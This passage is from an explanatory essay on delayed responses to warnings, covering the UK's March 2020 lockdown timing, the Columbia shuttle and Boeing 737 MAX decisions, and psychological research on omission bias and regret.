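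Some of the delay came from checking estimates. An Imperial College modeller told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SAGE and its modelling subgroup wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams before they would confirm a figure. On 11 February, Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die. The subgroup did not include such an estimate in its consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. The witness had an interest in saying that Imperial had been right first, and a number that important was worth checking. But infections that double every four days grow 27-fold in 19 days, so the wait might have done more harm than even a large error in Imperial's estimate.

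### Saving restrictions for the peak

On 3 March, when the UK had 39 confirmed cases, the government published a plan to contain the virus by tracing and isolating cases and, if that failed, to delay its spread. Ten days later SAGE concluded that there might be thousands of new infections a day. Growth alone can't explain the difference, because even if cases doubled every three days, 39 would become only about 400 in ten days. Testing had already missed most of the outbreak by 3 March.

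At this point SAGE was advising ministers to delay restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. The plan came from preparations for influenza and assumed that Britain could slow the virus but not prevent a large wave. Restrictions were costly, and the two most senior advisers, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, worried that the public would not keep to them for long. If people would stay at home for only a few weeks, it made some sense to choose the weeks when doing so would prevent the most infections.

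Hallett found that this idea, which became known as "behavioural fatigue", had no basis in behavioural science. In the second volume of her report, she also linked it to confusion over which of several groups was responsible for advising on behaviour. By her account, the "Stay at Home" message was effective at getting people to comply when the lockdown came.

The plan would have had another weakness even if fatigue had been real. To impose restrictions just before a peak, a government has to know how far the epidemic has progressed. Britain was underestimating its cases several times over, and it stopped testing in the community around the time it moved to the "delay" stage. If cases double every three and a half days, an official who underestimates them by a factor of four will act a week late.

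Whitty was also reluctant to go first. By 12 March containment had failed, but he "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment" and thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic, according to the Inquiry's report as quoted by Pym and Nathoo of the BBC. Hallett judged this wrong because what mattered was how far the virus had spread in Britain. The organisation's declaration would have given Whitty very little information about that.

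### From 13 to 23 March

On Friday 13 March the government began asking anyone with symptoms to stay at home for seven days. The same day, new modelling and SAGE's higher estimate of cases persuaded officials that the virus would overwhelm the NHS even with self-isolation and social distancing. On Monday the 16th the government advised everyone to reduce contact and asked whole households to isolate if one member fell ill. It closed schools, pubs and restaurants from the 20th. On the 22nd the mayor of London wrote in a letter, quoted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, that people were ignoring the advice and that shopping areas had been busy all weekend. The next evening Johnson ordered the country to stay at home.

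By then SAGE put the doubling time at three to four days. Almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days, which is about what that doubling time implies. Most of those who died had probably caught the virus around the time the government published its plan. London's intensive care units were on course to fill within ten days. If demand for beds was growing as fast as cases, the units then held between a tenth and a sixth of the COVID-19 patients it would take to fill them.

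Estimates of the doubling time had been longer earlier in the month. julesandjames (2023), a blog that compared evidence to the Inquiry with documents from the time, describes a revision from five days to three and argues that it should have changed policy at once. Over four weeks, infections grow about 49-fold if they double every five days and about 645-fold if they double every three. The Imperial modeller later estimated that the doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days.

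Accounts differ on who was responsible for the final week of delay. By the blog's account, Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE was calling for urgent and strict action from 16 March and that the government took another week to act. The blog finds no evidence of such a call in the documents. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, also says that experts had advised against any serious restrictions, though the Inquiry criticised him severely and he has reason to shift the blame. Hallett's account supports part of this complaint, since SAGE recommended holding back until the peak was closer. The delay before 13 March therefore resulted largely from how the evidence was interpreted. Ministers knew about the frightening worst case, but they also had scientific advice not to act on it yet.

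### Would a week have saved 23,000 lives?

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from evidence by Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and from a paper by Knock and colleagues. To produce such an estimate, modellers use records of the real epidemic to estimate how quickly the virus was spreading at each date. They then simulate the epidemic with the measures starting on a different date and count the deaths. The Inquiry subtracted the modelled deaths from the actual number, which must have been about 48,000, since 23,000 is 48% of that.

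The 48% figure is not high compared with the result of the simple formula, which gives a cut of about 70% in the wave if infections double every four days and all the same measures start a week earlier. The formula assumes that every later death depends on how many people were infected when the measures began, which may not be true for outbreaks inside care homes and hospitals.

According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, partly agreed. He wrote in a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that saying modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure overstated its certainty. More seriously, he found that the Inquiry's summary mentioned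 only an earlier lockdown, although Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

In the modelled scenario, the government issues its advice on 9 March and locks down on 16 March. Locking down on 16 March without any earlier action would presumably have saved fewer people, but neither the Inquiry nor the regulator gives an estimate for that case. SAGE did not realise how many cases there were until 13 March, four days after the modelled advice. Some of the 23,000 deaths therefore resulted from the failure to detect the outbreak, and it would be unfair to blame them all on ministers who hesitated once they knew.

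Connah (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, and that the main report had used the more careful "estimated" and "could have". He maintained that the finding stood because Hallett had relied on all the evidence and used the model only as an illustration. That evidence included considerable agreement among witnesses. One of them, writing in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, recalls that most thought the lockdown should have come a week earlier, while Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said three weeks. But they all knew what had happened that spring, and Fischhoff's students could hardly ignore such knowledge even when told to. The witnesses' agreement is therefore better evidence that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives than that a sensible government would have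 ordered one with the information it had on 16 March.

Other critics doubt that lockdowns did much. UnHerd (2025) calls the 48% figure "simply not credible". It cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. On this view, people were already frightened and staying at home, so the orders added little.

The two numbers conflict less than they seem to. If the 3% measures what a legal order adds to what people do anyway, it has little bearing on a scenario in which the advice, the closures and the order all come a week sooner. It is still a reason not to give the order most of the credit. Comparisons between countries also tend to understate the effect of lockdowns, because governments impose them when epidemics are already getting out of control, and many deaths in the following weeks come from infections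 that occurred before the order. We can't tell from the records of March 2020 how much Britons would have done unprompted, but the mayor's letter suggests that, at least in London, advice had not been enough by the 22nd.

The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. As Pym and Nathoo point out on their BBC page, the Inquiry did not suggest that the UK's death toll for the whole pandemic, about 227,000, would have been lower. People who escape infection in April can still be infected in the winter. An early lockdown saves their lives in the long run only if something better, such as treatments or the vaccines that Britain began to use in December 2020, arrives before they catch the virus.

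### The case for milder measures sooner

According to Hallett, lockdown did lasting damage by harming the economy, children's lives and people's mental health, delaying the diagnosis of other illnesses and worsening inequality. She rejected the claim that the governments were wrong to impose it on 23 March, because by then they had no acceptable alternative, but she criticised them for having put themselves in that position. She found that if they had introduced the measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter and "conceivably" might not have been necessary.

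Locking down earlier can make a lockdown shorter, because epidemics usually shrink more slowly than they grow. Suppose infections double every three and a half days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. A government that starts a week earlier begins with a quarter of the infections, so it needs four fewer weeks of lockdown to reach any given low level. Because it also started a week earlier, it can lift the order five weeks sooner. Anyone who expects a lockdown regardless should therefore want it early, even if they care only about the harm the lockdown itself causes.

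The suggestion that Britain could have avoided a lockdown is much less certain, and Hallett worded it cautiously. Nobody knows how well the advice of 16 March was working, because the lockdown order replaced it seven days later, before its effect could have shown clearly in hospital admissions. With a ten-day lag, a government needs about two weeks to find out whether a mild measure is enough. If the measure failed and infections kept doubling every three and a half days, they would grow 16-fold in that time. Britain could have taken that risk in early March, but not once London's intensive care units were ten days from full.

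### Governments that moved sooner

New Zealand announced its lockdown on the same day as Britain, 23 March 2020, when it had 102 confirmed cases and no deaths. Its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, remarked that Italy had once had 102 cases too. The cases could equally have been a small outbreak that contact tracers could handle or the start of a disaster, and the government chose to act before it knew which. By July the country had recorded 22 deaths. However, New Zealand is remote and could close its borders before the virus had arrived in hundreds of places at once, so a lockdown ordered on the same evidence might have achieved less in Britain.

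The UK's four governments can be compared more closely in autumn 2020, when they faced the same virus and had access to the same scientific advice. Scotland responded to local outbreaks quickly and strictly, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but waited until the 23rd to impose a two-week "firebreak", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. Even if infections were doubling only every two weeks, they would have multiplied about 2.4 times in those 18 days. England tried weaker measures before locking down on 5 November, and Hallett thought a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

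Scotland may have had other advantages, such as where outbreaks started, and a faster-spreading variant spread in all four nations that winter. But the delays in Wales and England are hard to explain by ambiguous warnings. By autumn, scientists understood the virus far better, testing had expanded, and everyone had seen the harm caused by a late lockdown.

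## How organisations come to treat a warning as normal

Some delays begin when staff receive a warning, investigate it and decide that it is nothing unusual. If that happens, nobody weighs the drawbacks of acting against the harm it might prevent. Ministers in Cardiff and London delayed at a later stage in autumn 2020, when they already knew that the coronavirus was dangerous.

### The Columbia foam strike

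The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a NASA case study (2011). Staff saw the strike on film the next day, engineers analysed it, and managers concluded that the crew was safe. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got in through a hole in the wing and melted it from the inside. All seven astronauts died.

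In *Facing ambiguous threats*, Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006) used the Columbia accident to study ambiguous warnings, which they call ambiguous threats. They had earlier written, with two other colleagues, about the "recovery window", the decision window for a threat that nobody has yet recognised. Columbia's recovery window was much shorter than its 16-day flight. The accident board later judged that rescuing the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had confirmed the damage within about a week.

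Managers spent that week on what Edmondson calls a confirmatory response, in which people look for reasons to keep believing what they already believe. Miller's *Ambiguous Threats* reports the term from a workshop. Spaceflight Now recounts that engineers wanted close-up pictures of the wing, but managers declined to ask for them. Taking pictures would have required little compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew, so even a small chance of serious damage justified them. But at least one senior manager thought the crew could do little about damage during the flight. Anyone who believes that will see no value in the pictures, because they could not help prevent a loss.

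### How an anomaly becomes the baseline

Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights, and those shuttles had returned safely. In her 1996 book on the shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how people get used to such a fault. She called this the normalization of deviance, and *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) sets out its steps.

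Challenger's boosters had rubber seals called O-rings, which engineers did not expect hot gas to erode. When they found slight erosion after an early, successful flight, they treated it as an anomaly. When it happened again, they reasoned that the design had enough redundancy to keep the crew safe, and they came to expect erosion. As it got worse, they expanded what they considered an acceptable risk. Comparing each reading with the last accepted one is dangerous because small increases compound. Ten successive increases of 20%, for example, would make a reading about six times as bad as the original.

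Safe returns provide some evidence that a fault is harmless, but less than they seem to. Suppose shuttles lose foam on 100 flights and all of them land safely. That would still happen 37% of the time if the risk of disaster were 1% per flight, and about 5% of the time if it were 3%. A hundred safe landings therefore can't show that a fault is safe enough to ignore when seven lives depend on it, and they are even weaker evidence if the pieces of foam are getting bigger.

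Earlier writers had blamed the Challenger disaster on groupthink, the pressure to agree within a close-knit group, during a conference call the night before the launch. Some engineers on the call wanted to postpone because of the cold. Vaughan objected that 34 people took part and some didn't know each other. She thought the decision to launch made sense only as the last of many decisions, each of which had made the next easier.

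A similar process may take only hours. In 1949 a crew landed to fight a wildfire at Mann Gulch, Montana, expecting a "ten o'clock fire", one they would contain by ten the next morning. Their leader told them to eat dinner first, and another man later stopped to take photographs. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, argued that the others took this calm behaviour as a sign that the fire was small, even as evidence grew that it was not. Thirteen men died. Weick inferred the crew's thinking from accounts of their actions, so his explanation is plausible but hard to test.

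As with the dam gauges, no inquiry counts the anomalies that engineers get used to and that prove harmless. NASA halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it was worst at handling faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

### Who has to prove what

Engineers were supposed to show that the shuttle was safe before a launch, but during Columbia's flight, those who were worried about the foam had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. They needed pictures to do that, but they had to demonstrate a need for the pictures before they could get them.

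This reversal matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose managers accept that a system is safe if the chance of disaster is below 1% and dangerous if the chance is above 50%. A warning that puts the chance at 10% proves neither. On the same evidence, work stops if the engineers must prove safety and continues if they must prove danger. The cost-loss rule avoids this problem because its threshold is the same whichever choice people regard as normal.

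The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that NASA safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it. It rejected NASA's statement to investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". Dunbar and Garud's *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* adds that staff found the foam strike hard to classify because they were judging it by two criteria, safety and meeting the schedule.

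### When each team has one piece

A warning can also look minor because no one sees all of it. Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of being real, and four teams each notice a different sign that is four times as likely if the threat is real. Each team would put the probability at about 4% and reasonably carry on as normal, but someone who saw all four signs would put it at about 72%. This assumes that the signs are independent; if they all came from the same faulty sensor, together they would provide little more evidence than one sign.

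Doubts can also disappear as a finding moves up an organisation. The team studying the foam strike on Columbia was unsure how big the foam was and where it had hit, and used a computer model that nobody had validated for such an impact. According to BTW Media, these uncertainties were lost as the analysis went up to senior managers, so the conclusion they received sounded more certain than it was.

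Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar problem with its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that FAA engineers reviewed the system in detail only after the first crash, and that some had never had a full picture of it before. A panel of international regulators found that the FAA had received its information in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while the Boeing unit that did most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf had 1,500, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights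 weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on the FAA, but they had access to internal documents and interviewed senior officials.

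Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the aircraft kept trimming its nose down. Officials had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that the order was clearly insufficient. It gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms that did not identify an MCAS failure, and it required no training. Three days after the order, Boeing described MCAS to airlines, many of which had asked for information.

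In early December FAA staff estimated that if MCAS was left as it was, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the new instructions to pilots. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the FAA expected to be ready by July 2019. Boeing expected to finish sooner. In late November a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish", and by the following March the company was aiming for 12 April.

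FAA leaders later defended this decision. Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's head in 2019, told Congress that the FAA is "data-driven" and had not known the root cause of the crash. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said that a repair was coming and that pilots were part of the system until then.

Dickson's written answers undermine the first defence. He said that when the FAA issued its order to pilots, the agency had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. Officials were therefore no longer waiting to learn whether the aircraft had a dangerous fault, but they still had to decide whether it should fly until the redesign was complete.

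### Testing the defence against the estimate

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes in 30 years implied a chance of about 2.4% of another MCAS crash during the seven months before the repair. The average of one crash every two years makes that wait look reckless, but it overstates the early risk because the estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and airlines had only a few hundred in the winter of 2018. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 233 such years. The chance would be somewhat higher if aircraft retired early.

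At nearly 200 deaths per crash, that is about five expected deaths. Grounding the whole fleet for seven months would have cost airlines and Boeing a great deal, so an official could honestly have thought it right to wait for the repair. But many passengers would surely have refused to board if they had seen the figure. The estimate itself is the bigger weakness.

FAA staff had assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS went wrong, but the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to a later inspector general's review quoted in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, against the four seconds that FAA guidance assumes, and had called the outcome "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence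 that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

If one crew in ten would fail instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July rises from about 2% to more than 20%. Because the risk depended so heavily on one guess, the FAA should have either tested the guess with ordinary airline crews in simulators or reduced the risk while it waited. Naming MCAS and requiring training would have cost far less than a grounding, as would pausing deliveries. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

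The estimate may not have reached the people who could have questioned it. Bahrami told investigators that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee who knew of it. In February 2019 he briefed two members of Congress, and agency officials called the Lion Air crash a "one-off". That month, a draft FAA review of MCAS found that Boeing had broken no rules, but the review covered whether the paperwork met the regulations, not whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

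### Three days in March 2019

On Sunday 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. If the December estimate had been right, the chance of a second MCAS crash by that date would have been about 1%. Officials therefore had to consider whether the two crashes were unrelated or their estimate had been much too low.

| Date | Groundings | The FAA's position |
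|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 March | China stops its airlines from flying the aircraft | Tells other countries that it has no data on which to act, and receives preliminary flight data |
| Tuesday 12 March | Regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore have joined by now | States in the evening that it has "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
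| Wednesday 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Grounds the aircraft at 3 p.m. |

Canada grounded the Boeing 737 Max 8 a few hours before the United States did. By then some 40 other countries had barred the aircraft, and Canadian officials cited satellite tracking that showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

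The FAA was waiting for evidence that the two flights had failed in the same way. By Monday it had raw flight data, but this was too coarse to compare with the detailed record from Lion Air. Early information about the aircraft's setup when it crashed also suggested that MCAS, which works only when the wing flaps are retracted, might not have been involved. On Wednesday morning Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths laid over each other and told him that investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were retracted. He went to the acting administrator and recommended grounding the fleet.

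The inspector general found that engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the 737 Max before the agency did so, because the crashes looked similar (Wallace, *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*). One of them drafted an analysis on 12 March that put the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An official said the analysis implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to NBC San Diego. Managers never reviewed it because the engineer lacked the detailed flight data to finish it.

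Taken at face value, the draft implies a risk of about 0.5% a day across the world's fleet. American airlines flew 74 of the 387 aircraft, so their risk over the three days of waiting was roughly 0.3%. That risk is small, and useful information was about to arrive, so this delay is easier to defend than the one in the winter. The inspector general also found that the delay followed the agency's usual practice, although he called the procedures outdated. But the FAA could have grounded the aircraft on Monday and let it fly again on Thursday if the flight paths had turned out to be different.

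In its statement on Tuesday, the FAA also complained that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify a grounding. That left the burden of proof with those who wanted to stop flying, while China and the others put it on those who wanted to continue. The FAA still lacked proof when it did act. Its emergency order (FAA, 2019) refers to "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause, which its engineers had suspected for days. The new evidence made the suspicion much stronger, but nobody had decided beforehand how strong it needed to be. In 2023 the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, as HSToday reports.

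The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Portland, Oregon. Nobody had died, but the agency grounded that model within hours, according to a statement by its administrator quoted by One Mile at a Time. The agency may have learned from 2019, but a hole in the side of an aircraft is also much easier to interpret than two similar flight paths.

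## Reluctance to cause harm by acting

Even an official who believes a flood warning may hesitate to order an evacuation, because the evacuation itself can hurt people. Frail patients may die when ambulances move them out of a hospital, and drivers may crash on crowded roads. Many people judge deaths caused by an official's order more harshly than flood deaths the order would have prevented, even if the order would cause fewer deaths. This tendency, called omission bias, could delay an evacuation even if everyone agreed on how likely the flood was.

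### The vaccination problem

Much of the research on reluctance to cause harm by acting began with a 1990 study by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who wants only to keep the child alive should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, recall that most people answered well below 9. The reluctant participants set their limit at about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

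Suppose the vaccine kills 6 in 10,000 children. A parent who will accept at most 5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine will refuse it, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the disease. If the parents of a million children all refused, 400 more children would die than if they had all accepted.

People with a limit of 5 in effect count a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu. In an emergency, the same weighting would make an official wait for a higher chance of disaster before acting. Suppose an evacuation would kill two people and a flood would kill 100 if everyone stayed. An official who counts all deaths equally should evacuate if the chance of a flood is above 2%. An official who counts each death caused by the evacuation as two will wait until the chance is above 4%. The bias changes the decision only if the chance is between those two figures, so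 it would not affect an official who put the chance at 30%. But an official who refuses to cause any death by an order would never evacuate the town, however likely the flood.

The reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. People seem to object partly to exchanging one set of victims for another. Baron and Ritov mention a similar argument from 1972, when researchers were considering weakening hurricanes by seeding their clouds. Opponents said seeding would be wrong even if it reduced the total harm, because a seeded storm would hurt different people and the decision-makers would be responsible for that harm.

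People are even more reluctant to vaccinate when they can't tell which children the vaccine could kill. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) describes a version of the vaccination problem in which only children in a certain risk group can die from the vaccine, but no test can show who belongs to it. People were more reluctant in this version, although the overall risk was the same. Doctors deciding whether to evacuate a hospital face the same ambiguity if they know that the journey will kill a few patients but can't tell which.

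### Harm done by keeping quiet

Because vaccines are controversial, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) also used everyday stories in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, a club tennis player called John is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Lendl orders the dressing himself and John deliberately says nothing. Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins the match in both endings.

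Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one thought it was worse. In a second story, a witness lets the police fine an innocent driver, either by lying or by staying silent; 68% thought silence was less bad, and nobody thought it was worse. Many said John did less to cause the stomach ache when he kept quiet. One wrote that John doesn't plant the seed, "he just lets it grow". Spranca and his colleagues considered this a mistake, because John knew he could prevent the illness by speaking.

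The effect was weaker in a follow-up that made John's intentions clearer. In this version, John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it, and only 10 of 33 people thought that recommending it would have been worse than staying silent. Some of the original difference may therefore have come from doubt about how much the silent John wanted Lendl to fall ill.

Another experiment posed a choice closer to an official's. An infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In other versions, the two percentages were swapped. Forty-eight people rated treating and not treating from −100 to 100, imagining themselves as a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Averaged over both versions, not treating scored 16 points higher than treating. The gap was largest for the public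 health official, at 23 points, although the differences between roles could have been due to chance.

However, this preference seldom reversed the decision. People rated doing nothing above the safer treatment in only 13% of cases. When doing nothing was safer, they preferred the treatment in 2% of cases. Based on these figures, omission bias would delay some emergency orders, mostly where the choice was already close.

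Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, following a plan they had registered in advance. In the original, each student saw all the endings side by side, which could have encouraged them to look for a difference. In the replication, each person read only one ending of each story. People still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful inaction, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. With a difference of that size, a random reader of the harmful act would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the inaction about 62% of the time. The gap in the compensation they thought the victim should receive was similar, at 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations.

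*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 results from 21 samples and found the same average effect, 0.45. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 (slight) to 0.77 (large). Some of the paper's tests suggested that journals had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

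The evidence is therefore better on how people judge a harmful order than on whether they would give one. An official with no omission bias might still wait because they expect voters and reviewers to have it. Students' ratings also cannot show how large the bias is in a minister or a chief executive. The students who imagined being a health official had no advisers, no legal duty to protect anyone and no experience of similar cases, and nobody suffered if they chose badly. The bias might be weaker in real officials because of their experience, or stronger because of public scrutiny.

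### Parents who refused a vaccine

The best-known test outside the laboratory concerned the vaccine for pertussis (whooping cough), which some parents feared could kill or permanently injure a child in rare cases. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused it for their children or planned to. These parents were more likely than the others to think that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They also showed more omission bias in test questions, even when compared with parents who held the same beliefs about the danger.

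One of the test questions involved an imaginary flu vaccine. According to MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015), the parents who objected to the real vaccine would accept an average of only 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from the imaginary one to prevent 10 from flu. They were in effect counting a death from the vaccine as about four times as bad as a death from flu.

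The survey can't show that omission bias led parents to refuse. Parents might have refused first and adopted the principle afterwards to justify their choice, and readers of a magazine that debated the vaccine were hardly typical. A later study of parents, *When taking action means accepting responsibility* (2021), suggests a possible mechanism. Parents with a stronger omission bias expected to feel more guilt if a vaccine harmed their child, and less guilt if the child caught a disease a vaccine would have prevented. This difference in expected guilt accounted for their greater resistance to vaccination.

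Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, objected that this research had shown neither a preference for omissions nor a bias. When they asked 103 students and 192 other adults about a vaccine that was as risky as the disease, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. They argued that earlier questionnaires had made people seem more reluctant than they were, for example by asking for the highest death rate they would tolerate, which is much harder to answer than whether they would vaccinate. Few people mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices. The best predictor of their choices was which outcome they expected to regret more, and this led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

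The first half of the objection considerably weakens the evidence from the vaccine studies. It weakens the tennis story much less, because that story involves no probabilities and gave a similar result when each person saw only one ending. The force of the second half depends on who is deciding. A parent who would be tormented for life by having caused a child's death has some reason to consider that regret, and it may be unfair to call doing so an error. An official deciding for 100,000 people has a much weaker excuse, because the official's future regret is tiny compared with what happens to those people.

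### Regret after an earlier loss

People who choose so as to avoid regret will lean towards inaction if they expect to regret acting more, and classic research suggests that they do. In a 1982 story by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor misses out on $1,200 by switching shares and another misses out on the same amount by keeping them. A large majority of respondents thought that the one who switched would feel more regret.

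Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, suspected that the answer would change if something had already gone wrong. They told Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams both lost 3–0. One coach had fielded three new players and the other had kept the same team. Some students also learned how the previous match had gone. The table combines the answers from three experiments.

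| Previous match | Coach who changed the team feels more regret | Coach who kept the team feels more regret |
|---|---|---|
| Won 4–0 | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost 4–0 | 31% | 69% |

When there had been an earlier defeat, most people thought the coach who did nothing would feel worse after the second. Students who rated responsibility also held that coach more responsible for the second defeat, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in regret.

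This effect depended on whom the team had lost to. In another experiment, both coaches had amateur teams. When the teams had first lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. When the teams had lost to top professionals, the students split almost evenly, 27 to 23. An amateur coach learns almost nothing from a loss to professionals about whether the team needs changing.

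This may partly explain why the FAA grounded the 737 MAX faster in 2024 than in 2019. It also suggests that a disaster will not make all officials quicker to act. A county that lost people to a late hurricane evacuation might order the next one early, while its fire service remained as slow as before. But the students were guessing how somebody else would feel, and nobody asked them what they would do in the coach's position. The experiments also didn't cover the opposite case, an official whose last evacuation was a false alarm.

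### Which choice counts as doing nothing

Omission bias is a preference for whatever people see as doing nothing. Doing nothing usually also leaves things as they are, so omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference for the status quo. In 1992, Ritov and Baron separated the two by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted to preserve them. People tended to let the change happen. Later experiments by Maurice Schweitzer, and by Baron and Ritov, found some preference for the status quo as well as omission bias.

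In real decisions, which choice counts as the action is often debatable. A vaccination campaign continues until somebody stops it, so stopping it is an action. But each injection is also an action, done to a healthy person on the government's advice. The government may seem to have caused the death if that person dies of a blood clot, but not if someone still waiting for an appointment dies of COVID-19. A minister who sees the injections as the action will therefore see stopping them as the cautious choice.

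European governments faced this choice in March 2021, after reports of blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Poynter (2021) counted a few dozen cases among 17 million people vaccinated in Europe and the UK. Denmark and Norway were among the first to suspend the vaccine, Ireland and the Netherlands followed on Sunday 14 March, and Germany, France and Italy stopped the next day. "We must always err on the side of caution", the Dutch health minister, Hugo de Jonge, said in The Times of Israel's *Why have several countries halted AstraZeneca vaccinations?*

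On the 16th Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency, said there was "no indication" that the vaccine had caused the clots, according to PolitiFact. Two days later her agency confirmed that the vaccine was safe and effective, and updated its advice on side effects. Scientists have since concluded that the vaccine did cause clots in very rare cases, so the danger was real, though small for most people.

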